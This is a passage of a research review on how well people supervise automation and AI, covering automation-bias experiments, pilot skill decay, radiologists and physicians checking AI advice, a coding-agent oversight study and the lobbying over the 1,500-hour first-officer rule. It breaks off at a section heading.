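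Todd and Thomas thought these differences could be due to chance, which is plausible with so many ratings. If the airline paired its pilots at random, only about seven of the flights would have had two low-hour pilots. The small numbers also make it hard to conclude much from the lack of a difference in flying. About 49 flights would have had a low-hour first officer, who would have flown perhaps half of the approaches. If high-hour first officers missed a target on 10% of their approaches, low-hour ones would have had to miss it on about 23% for the difference to be statistically significant. The audit can rule out a very large gap in skill on routine flights, but low-hour first officers could still have made substantially more mistakes.

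The airline had also selected and trained its low-hour pilots, and crews knew someone was watching them. Captains may have flown the harder approaches themselves and left the easier ones to new first officers. Werfelman reports that the researchers recognised this possibility, and that the audit covered only normal flights. They proposed giving low-hour and high-hour pilots the same emergency in a simulator.

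## Laboratory and simulator experiments on supervising automation

Experimenters choose when an automated aid fails, so they can give low-hour and high-hour pilots the same emergency, which was not possible in the Australian audit. Their results help show whether general experience makes people better at supervising automation, whether practice with its failures does, and how long any improvement lasts.

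Most of these experiments use an aid that monitors some equipment, announces problems and suggests what to do about them. People who rely on it can make omission errors, which are missing a problem because the aid did not announce it, and commission errors, which are following the aid when it is wrong. Both lower the overseer's catch rate.

### What an automated aid does to vigilance

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did simplified flying tasks on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an aid that gave instructions on when to press. Of 100 events, the aid gave no instruction for six and the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always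 right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. If a mistake on an event where the aid failed did twice as much damage as a mistake on one where it worked, the students would have been better off without it.

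On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it even though they underrated its reliability, so simply telling overseers that a system makes mistakes may not change how they work.

### Whether experience protects professionals

Pilots are a better test than students of whether experience helps, because students have no professional habits to fall back on. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. The more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, as one would expect if pilots learn from uneventful hours that checking is unnecessary. But the experimenters could not assign experience at random, and pilots with more hours also tend to be older and to have trained in a different period.

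The experimenters also tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, but it could also be a trait of people who are careful in general. The experiment provides no evidence that an employer can create this feeling by instruction.

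Some pilots later remembered seeing signs of trouble that had not been there. They had expected certain cues to accompany an alert, and when they explained their decisions, they described those cues as if they had checked them. An overseer's claim to have verified an output is therefore poor evidence that they did.

A 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both beginners and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention, as the flaps and the radio did for the Colgan first officer. The review also found automation bias in both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

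Experience may still reduce the problem in some jobs. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that more experienced radiologists were less swayed by wrong AI advice, though it still influenced them. Experience probably helps most when it teaches people to judge the matter for themselves, as reading thousands of scans does. Watching an autopilot hold its altitude for years teaches a pilot much less about when it will fail to do so, and doesn't guarantee that the pilot understands the system. Studies from the 1990s summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation found pilots misreading the automation's modes and unsure what it was doing and why.

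Training that "cannot prevent" errors may still reduce them. Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

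The explanation cut commission errors by about a third, from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but had no effect on omission errors. The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the second person made no significant difference to either kind. The second student did have arithmetic problems to do, but real co-pilots are busy too, and Skitka notes that a parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. A briefing this short is worth giving, but the students who heard it still wrongly followed the aid more than two times out of six.

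### Letting trainees meet the failures

Psychologists in Berlin tested how being caught out by an automation failure differs from only hearing about such failures. They used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When something breaks, an aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Operators can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for only ten seconds. They also have two side tasks to do.

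In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on this system and analysed the results of 23. All of them learned to find faults by hand and were warned that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed. Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

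| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute just before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students whose training included missed alarms were far better at catching the first one after training. By the second, the other students had caught up, because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The training was valuable because it taught that lesson safely, whereas for an overseer of a dangerous system, the first failure may be the only one that matters.

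The training did not help with false diagnoses. Students who had learned not to rely on the alarm still trusted the aid's diagnoses once an alarm had sounded. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees encountered false diagnoses. Afterwards they checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

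People evidently decide how far to trust each function of a machine separately, which is sensible because one function can be reliable while another isn't. A course therefore has to stage every important kind of failure, and this will be harder for AI than for a life-support simulator with a handful of known faults. Gaube and colleagues point out that AI systems which act more independently can produce new anomalies, and that a model's performance can change over time. The failures staged in a course may therefore not resemble the ones that occur a year later.

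The same laboratory tested the lesson about false diagnoses on a larger sample. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used 88 students who had first passed a test of finding faults without help. Half of them met a false diagnosis at the very start of the session. The aid then got either five or 20 faults right before it gave a false diagnosis at the end. The table shows how many students accepted that last diagnosis:

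| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, seeing the aid fail once early on cut the share of students who accepted its wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. Students who had seen the failure also checked 97% of the relevant readings before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply, then rose slowly as it kept working, but stayed below that of students who had seen no failure.

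People who check more data do not always catch more errors. Of the 11 students who accepted the false diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. An employer could require overseers to open the underlying data before approving an output and use a log to confirm that they did, but these five students would have passed that check.

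Neither experiment measured how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so their ability to tell correct diagnoses from incorrect ones (d′) is unknown. The extra readings suggest that these students were gathering better evidence and not just becoming more suspicious, but a trial of a real training course should also count how often trainees wrongly override the system.

### Skills that fade with disuse

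An overseer who catches a failure may then have to do the machine's job by hand. Pilots who rarely fly by hand might lose the ability, and the evidence suggests that they lose some skills much sooner than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a classic 1971 study of instrument flying, in which researchers trained people until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The students could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had lost much of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations.

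US rules on recent practice follow the same pattern. Pilots may still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but after six months they may no longer fly on instruments, which demands more thinking.

Airline pilots keep flying, but automation does much of the work. Casner and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, almost 12 times what the 1,500-hour rule requires. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two of them also flew without the flight director, a display that tells the pilot where to steer. None of the 16 practised navigating with the older radio beacons alone.

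The pilots retained their manual flying skills well. During arrivals and approaches, they did not stray significantly more often from the assigned course, speed or altitude when they flew manually than when the autopilot was on. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which stores the route and shows the aircraft's place on a map. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a mistake. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. The pilots could still tune the radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they did not keep consulting the chart and working out what came next.

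The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate themselves. That is plausible, but distractible people might navigate badly however much they practised. The experiment found weak navigation skills, but nobody had tested these pilots when they were new, so the researchers could only infer that the skills had declined.

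A larger study also found some erosion in handling. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew an approach by hand using only the basic instruments. It compared equal groups of captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, because long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and so get less practice. The groups differed significantly in how closely they held the approach path, and the paper concludes that automation erodes fine motor skills. This need not contradict the results from the 16 Boeing pilots. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as more than 10 knots or 300 feet, while an average deviation also reflects small losses of precision.

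Both studies are relevant to using flight hours as a qualification, because a pilot's skills can decline even as logged hours accumulate. The 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year but lacked practice at the particular tasks that the computer had taken over. A minimum-hours requirement does not distinguish between flying time and practice at those tasks.

More recent writing has focused on remedies. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes a method for keeping airline pilots in practice and argues that too little manual flying contributed to several accidents in which crews lost control. The argument relies on accident cases, which lack a comparison group, and the method still needs a trial. The 2024 paper *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* examines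 whether AI assistance erodes skills in the same way, perhaps without people noticing.

### Faults and stall warnings without notice

Casner and colleagues also gave each 747 pilot three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces them. The first two affected only the pilot's own altimeter and heading indicator, so the pilot could have found the correct values by looking across the cockpit. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed display wrong. The co-pilot, who was working for the experimenters, did as he was told but offered no help.

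| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | All airspeed displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many had trouble with the later steps of the overseer's task. With the faulty altimeter, all five pilots who did not cross-check left their assigned altitude, as did seven of those who did cross-check. In the airspeed failure, 15 of the 16 pilots diagnosed the problem correctly, but 15 also slowed down until the stick shaker warned of a stall.

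This test comes closer to what happened near Buffalo than the exercises Colgan's pilots had practised, in which everyone knew that a stall warning was coming. Fourteen of the 16 pilots responded well at first by lowering the nose, the opposite of what the Colgan captain did, although only five added thrust. Half of the pilots then set off the warning repeatedly, between four and 13 times each. They had retained the trained reaction to a stall warning but could not work out how to prevent another.

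Seven pilots said their airline refresher courses at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled none of the three failures better than the other nine did. With so few pilots, the comparison could have detected only a large benefit. Casner and colleagues offer another explanation, that such courses may rehearse a few familiar failures and leave pilots unprepared for unfamiliar ones. If so, the pilots had the same problem as the Berlin students, whose training helped only with the kind of failure they had already met.

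The results do not mean that half of all 747 crews would repeatedly come close to stalling, because in a real cockpit the second pilot would speak up and the alerting system would normally be working. But these pilots had volunteered for a test of their flying and knew researchers were watching, which should have made them more alert than on an ordinary night flight.

### Long shifts, rare failures and real stakes

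Laboratory experiments fit several failures into a short time. In the Berlin experiment with missed alarms, the aid failed three times in 100 minutes, about 18,000 times as often as a system that fails once in 10,000 hours. A student who has just seen the aid fail has more reason to keep checking than an overseer who has checked for three years without finding anything, so experiments may make people look more vigilant than they would be at work.

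Real shifts are also longer than the test runs in the two Berlin experiments, which lasted about two hours at most. The Colgan captain had been awake for at least 15 hours when his stall warning went off.

On the other hand, participants may have been less careful than they would be if lives depended on their work. The Berlin students earned €40 or €70 for taking part and Skitka's earned course credit, so they lost nothing by accepting a wrong diagnosis. In the 1998 study, pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. But the safety driver in Tempe was watching television when a pedestrian's life depended on her. High stakes do not seem to be enough to keep people attentive when nothing has gone wrong for a long time.

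The failure training worked on engineering students with a few hours' practice, but experienced operators might gain less from it because they have older habits to undo, or more because they know better what a real fault looks like.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how long the benefit lasts. The students who met missed alarms in training faced the next one later the same day. In the other Berlin experiment, those who had seen an early failure encouragingly kept up their extra checking for the whole two hours, but their advantage in catching the final false diagnosis was smaller after a longer run of correct ones. After five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 accepted the false one, against six of those who had not seen an early failure. After 20, the figures were two and three. These numbers are too small to show whether the effect was fading. The four-month study of instrument flying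 gives some reason for concern, because the ability to recognise abnormal situations was among those that had deteriorated. A direct test would be to return trainees to ordinary work with a reliable aid for several months, then stage a failure without telling them.

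## Experiments with people checking the output of AI

The aids in the simulator experiments dealt with a few gauges and a short list of faults. Today's AI systems interpret scans, diagnose patients and write software, and checking this work can take as much knowledge as doing it. Several recent trials compare how well different people catch the mistakes. They provide evidence on four possible qualification requirements: knowledge of the subject, familiarity with AI tools, a general course on AI, and practice on known errors.

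### Experienced radiologists and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The system suggested the right category for all of the first ten mammograms and the wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40. The years of experience in the table come from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

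| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the aid was right | Correct when the aid was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The most experienced readers corrected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still missed more than half of them. All three groups rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions. The least experienced readers therefore corrected wrong suggestions at about the same rate as they rejected right ones, which puts their d′ near zero. The d′ values are somewhat too low, because a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category counts as having missed the error.

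Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 test mammograms. By the figures in the table, the three groups were right on about 62%, 64% and 71%, so only the group with fifteen years of experience roughly matched that result.

Real AI systems make far fewer mistakes than that, and no patient's care depended on these readings. Radiologists can be poor at catching an AI's errors and still do better with it than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of two radiologists reading each scan. Both methods correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

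Dratsch's readers always had the aid, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that includes this comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings on their own, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Extensive experience seems to have fully protected readers from the AI's errors, though with so few readers the result could reflect a few cautious individuals.

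### Residents with and without breast-imaging training

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a large gap between doctors at different stages of the same training. They tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists). Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging. Each resident judged 15 invented cases, some with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and some with an estimate that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

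Early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimates were good and 45.3% when they were wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. The difference was greatest when the patient had cancer and the AI's estimate was too low, which cut the early-stage residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%.

On a five-point scale, the advanced residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage residents. This suggests the advanced residents were better at telling good estimates from bad ones, since a general distrust of AI would have lowered both ratings.

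The residents resisted wrong advice much better than radiologists with 15 years' experience, probably because the residents read written descriptions of the findings and did not have to interpret images. If a report describes a suspicious mass, anyone who knows what such a mass means can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. A radiologist looking at a mammogram first has to decide whether the mass is there. The study cannot separate the effect of the breast-imaging placement from that of the extra years, because every advanced resident had both.

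Overseers can know enough to catch an AI's errors and still miss them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that eye-tracking showed readers looking less often and more briefly when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers had found most of these cancers unaided. With the AI, they failed to notice many of them, as the Colgan pilots failed to notice their falling airspeed, and more knowledge of breast cancer would not necessarily have helped.

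### Who gains from working with AI

Resisting bad advice is only part of using an AI well. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured the overall effect of AI help on the accuracy of 140 radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a chest X-ray showed each of 15 conditions. The researchers compared how far the estimates were from the reference answers with and without the AI's predictions. Averaged across the conditions, the effect ranged from making one radiologist's estimates 1.3 points less accurate to making another's 1.4 points more accurate.

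None of the usual qualifications predicted who would gain. The researchers looked at whether a radiologist had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest imaging or had used AI tools before. They combined all three to divide the radiologists into a group the AI should help more and a group it should help less. The two groups gained an average of 0.07 and 0.09 points. The margin of error on each figure was about 0.3, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But a perfect predictor would have split the radiologists into a half that gained 0.47 points on average and a half that lost 0.36.

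This result is compatible with the mammography experiment. An experienced radiologist may lose less when the AI is wrong but also gain less when it is right, because they have often reached the right answer already, and the two effects can cancel out. In a systematic review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, several studies found larger gains for less experienced readers, but many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience, which makes it hard to separate experience from individual ability. Yu's findings are a reason not to assume that a senior person will make better use of an AI, but they don't show that seniority is useless for catching its errors.

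Yu and colleagues also found that weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from AI than stronger ones, and showed how researchers could wrongly conclude that they did. When they used the same scans to measure unaided skill and the gain from AI, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more, because people who had scored badly through bad luck without the AI tended to do better the next time. When they used separate scans, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. An employer that retested its lowest-scoring overseers after a training course could see a similar improvement even if the course taught them nothing.

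Experts can also be too ready to reject good advice. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine, about 75% of studies have found that people tend to distrust and override algorithms, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

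### Programmers who supervise a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, measured subject knowledge and familiarity with AI separately. Each participant worked through six short Python programming tasks in two rounds of three. Each round included one program with a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal.

Participants who rated themselves beginners at Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041). People who often handed long tasks to an AI agent were not detectably more thorough or better at finding its mistakes.

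One of the tasks suggests why. The agent had to write a program that kept a running total of a customer's charges, but its program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code might not expose the error. A participant who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would see at once that the total was not zero, but thinking of that test requires understanding what the program should do. People can use agents every day without practising this, especially if they examine the code only when something visibly breaks, as one interviewee described doing.

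*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. If people follow bad advice because they cannot judge the matter themselves, learning about AI in general will not solve the problem.

The coding study also shows why employers can't rely on overseers to know their own limits. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident. Of the 43 hidden defects that participants failed to fix, 34 were in programs they rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence.

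### Courses on using AI

A general course on AI typically covers what the systems can do, how to write instructions for them and why they make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT if they wished. Half received the advice unchanged, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors inserted in three of the six cases.

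The physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with unchanged advice and 76.1% in the other group.

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered the average there by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

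Twenty hours of training clearly did not make these physicians immune to the AI's errors. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

The same problem affects a more encouraging trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which physicians in Pakistan worked with or without GPT-4o. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required all participants to have at least ten hours of training. According to LUMS, the university whose researchers led the trial, the 58 participants averaged 71% with the model and 43% with conventional resources. This gain of 28 points, compared with 2 points in Goh's trial, may not be due to the training, because the trials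 used different versions of the model and different physicians. The physicians in Pakistan also had far more room to improve, since those in Goh's trial scored 74% without the model.

None of these trials compared trained physicians with untrained ones. A direct test would randomly assign physicians to take the course or wait for it, give both groups the same mix of right and wrong advice, and compare how often they caught the wrong advice and how often they overrode the right advice.

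Such a test should also include people who work without the AI, because a person can reach the same wrong answer as the AI without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients. Their only preparation was a 30-minute introduction to the software. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion, and 38.8% of the time if the AI ran in the background and they couldn't see it.

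About two-thirds of the apparent deference would therefore have happened anyway, because the cases were difficult and misled the doctors and the AI in the same way. The remaining 17 percentage points were not statistically significant. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three more often with the AI than without it (74.6% against 62.3%). At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, but independent doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which consultations had used the AI.

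### Practice on known errors

The coding study provides some evidence on learning from specific mistakes. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed, so those who had missed the hidden defect learned that their work had failed. In the second round, participants fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. The researchers also recorded how far participants got each time:

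| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 programs) | Round 2 (35 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds. In the second round, more participants checked the right things and, above all, understood what they saw. When their own tests had exposed the defect, participants recognised it in 11 of 15 programs in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The improvements in recognising and fixing defects remained significant after the researchers allowed for differences in task difficulty.

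Every participant received the feedback, so part of the gain could have come from ordinary practice with the tasks and the software. Some participants also became suspicious. One recalled being confident about all three tasks, failing one, and concluding that the questions might contain a trap.

Another comparison in the study suggests that vigilance can fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the Berlin students who had seen their aid fail kept up their extra checking for two hours, so a single success may not usually have such a large effect.

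The first ten mammograms that Dratsch's radiologists read all came with correct suggestions, which the researchers included to make the aid credible. Flawless practice like this left students in Berlin less prepared for the first missed alarm, so some of the radiologists' poor performance may reflect how they were introduced to the aid. An experiment that gave experienced and inexperienced radiologists either flawless or faulty practice cases could show how much experience and the type of practice each matter, and whether one can make up for the other.

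Of the four possible requirements, subject knowledge has the most consistent support in studies of people checking AI, including radiologists, residents and programmers. However, all of these studies compared people who already differed in other ways. Practice on known errors has better experimental support, which comes from the Berlin simulator. The coding study suggests that the benefit could extend to checking AI, but nobody has shown that it lasts in a real job. General courses may help, but the trials so far cannot show that they do. Familiarity with AI tools has the weakest case, because neither the coding study nor Yu's study found any benefit from it.

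Subject knowledge and practice probably work best together. Practice can show programmers that they need to test refunds, but they still have to know what the correct balance should be. People with knowledge but no practice may make the same mistake as the screening readers, who could recognise a cancer but looked less carefully when the AI had not marked it.

How the AI presents its answer may matter as much as any of these. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, to different forms of AI advice. When the AI gave a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists adopted it in 25 to 31% of cases. When the wrong diagnosis was at the top of a list of five, they adopted it in 63 to 80%. Because the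 groups were randomly assigned, experience cannot explain the gap. However, the AI did not make the same mistakes in each format, so some of its errors may have been more believable.

### When the AI knows more than the overseer

Subject knowledge is less useful as a safeguard if the AI knows more than the people available to check it. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems "scalable oversight". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Confirmation bias* by having members of the public judge an AI's answers. The judges knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

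In the first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions on subjects they were unlikely to know, with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and all of them could then question it freely. Reading both sides made participants more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. It may have made them more sceptical without making them much better at telling when scepticism was justified.

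In the second experiment, people could check the model's answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. Some also received guidance from the model on how to investigate its claims, but this gave no overall advantage either. An overseer without subject knowledge can evidently carry out the recommended checks and become more confident in a wrong answer.

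Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a language model did better than either could alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to get the right answer. This is consistent with participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. The teams probably did well partly because the people had knowledge that the model lacked, rather than because they were good at detecting flaws in its arguments. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so an overseer who knows enough to catch one model's errors may be much less effective with its successor.

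### Losing the skills that checking requires

Using AI may also erode the subject knowledge that makes people good at checking its output. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

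The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it persisted after adjustment for other factors. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the patients before and after exposure were different people. A seasonal change or a shift in who came for unaided procedures could explain some of the drop. The study was also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

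If the effect is real, the doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have stopped searching as carefully because they were used to the AI prompting them. A doctor who has lost the habit of searching might recover it after a few unaided procedures, but one who has lost the ability to recognise adenomas would need more practice. The 747 pilots' trouble navigating without the computer looks more like a lost habit.

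Patients may still be better off with the AI overall. Two randomised trials found that it raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. Those gains would outweigh a six-point loss in unaided procedures if doctors used the AI in at least 30 to 40% of colonoscopies. The loss is more serious for oversight, because finding what the AI has missed depends on the doctor's own search.

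Trainees face a different risk. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability a person once had, from "never-skilling", in which a person relies on AI too early to develop the ability. In one example, a medical student has a chatbot list the possible causes of sudden breathlessness and so never learns to tell heart problems from lung problems. The evidence the paper cites is weaker than the colonoscopy study. Trainees who rely heavily on AI tend to score lower on measures of critical thinking, but weaker students may also be more inclined to use AI.

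Never-skilling would make years of experience a less reliable qualification. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment averaged 15 years in the job by 2023, so they had learned to read mammograms largely without modern AI. Radiologists who reach 15 years in the 2040s may have worked with AI from the start, and their experience may not make them as good at spotting its mistakes.

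## The lobbying over pilot qualifications, 2009 to 2026

Congress took the 1,500-hour minimum for first officers from an older rule. Captains already needed an ATP certificate, which required 1,500 hours, and Congress extended the certificate requirement to first officers. Neither the accident record nor the experiments show that 1,500 hours is the right minimum for a first officer.

The National Air Disaster Alliance/Foundation, which represents crash survivors and victims' families, dated congressional approval of the figure to October 2009, about four months before the NTSB adopted its report on the Buffalo crash. The alliance did so in a dissent included in the FAA's *First Officer Qualifications Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2010), the report of a committee that advised the agency on the new requirements.

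The head of the FAA, Randy Babbitt, told a congressional subcommittee in February 2010 that simply raising total hours, whatever their quality, was not an appropriate way to make pilots more proficient (Werfelman 2010, *Counting the Hours*). He wanted pilots to complete training in particular areas, such as icing, high altitude and working in a crew, so that airlines could see which skills each pilot had. The advisory committee began its 90-day term on 19 July, and President Obama signed the 1,500-hour requirement into law on 1 August, before the committee had recommended anything.

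### What each side wanted in 2010

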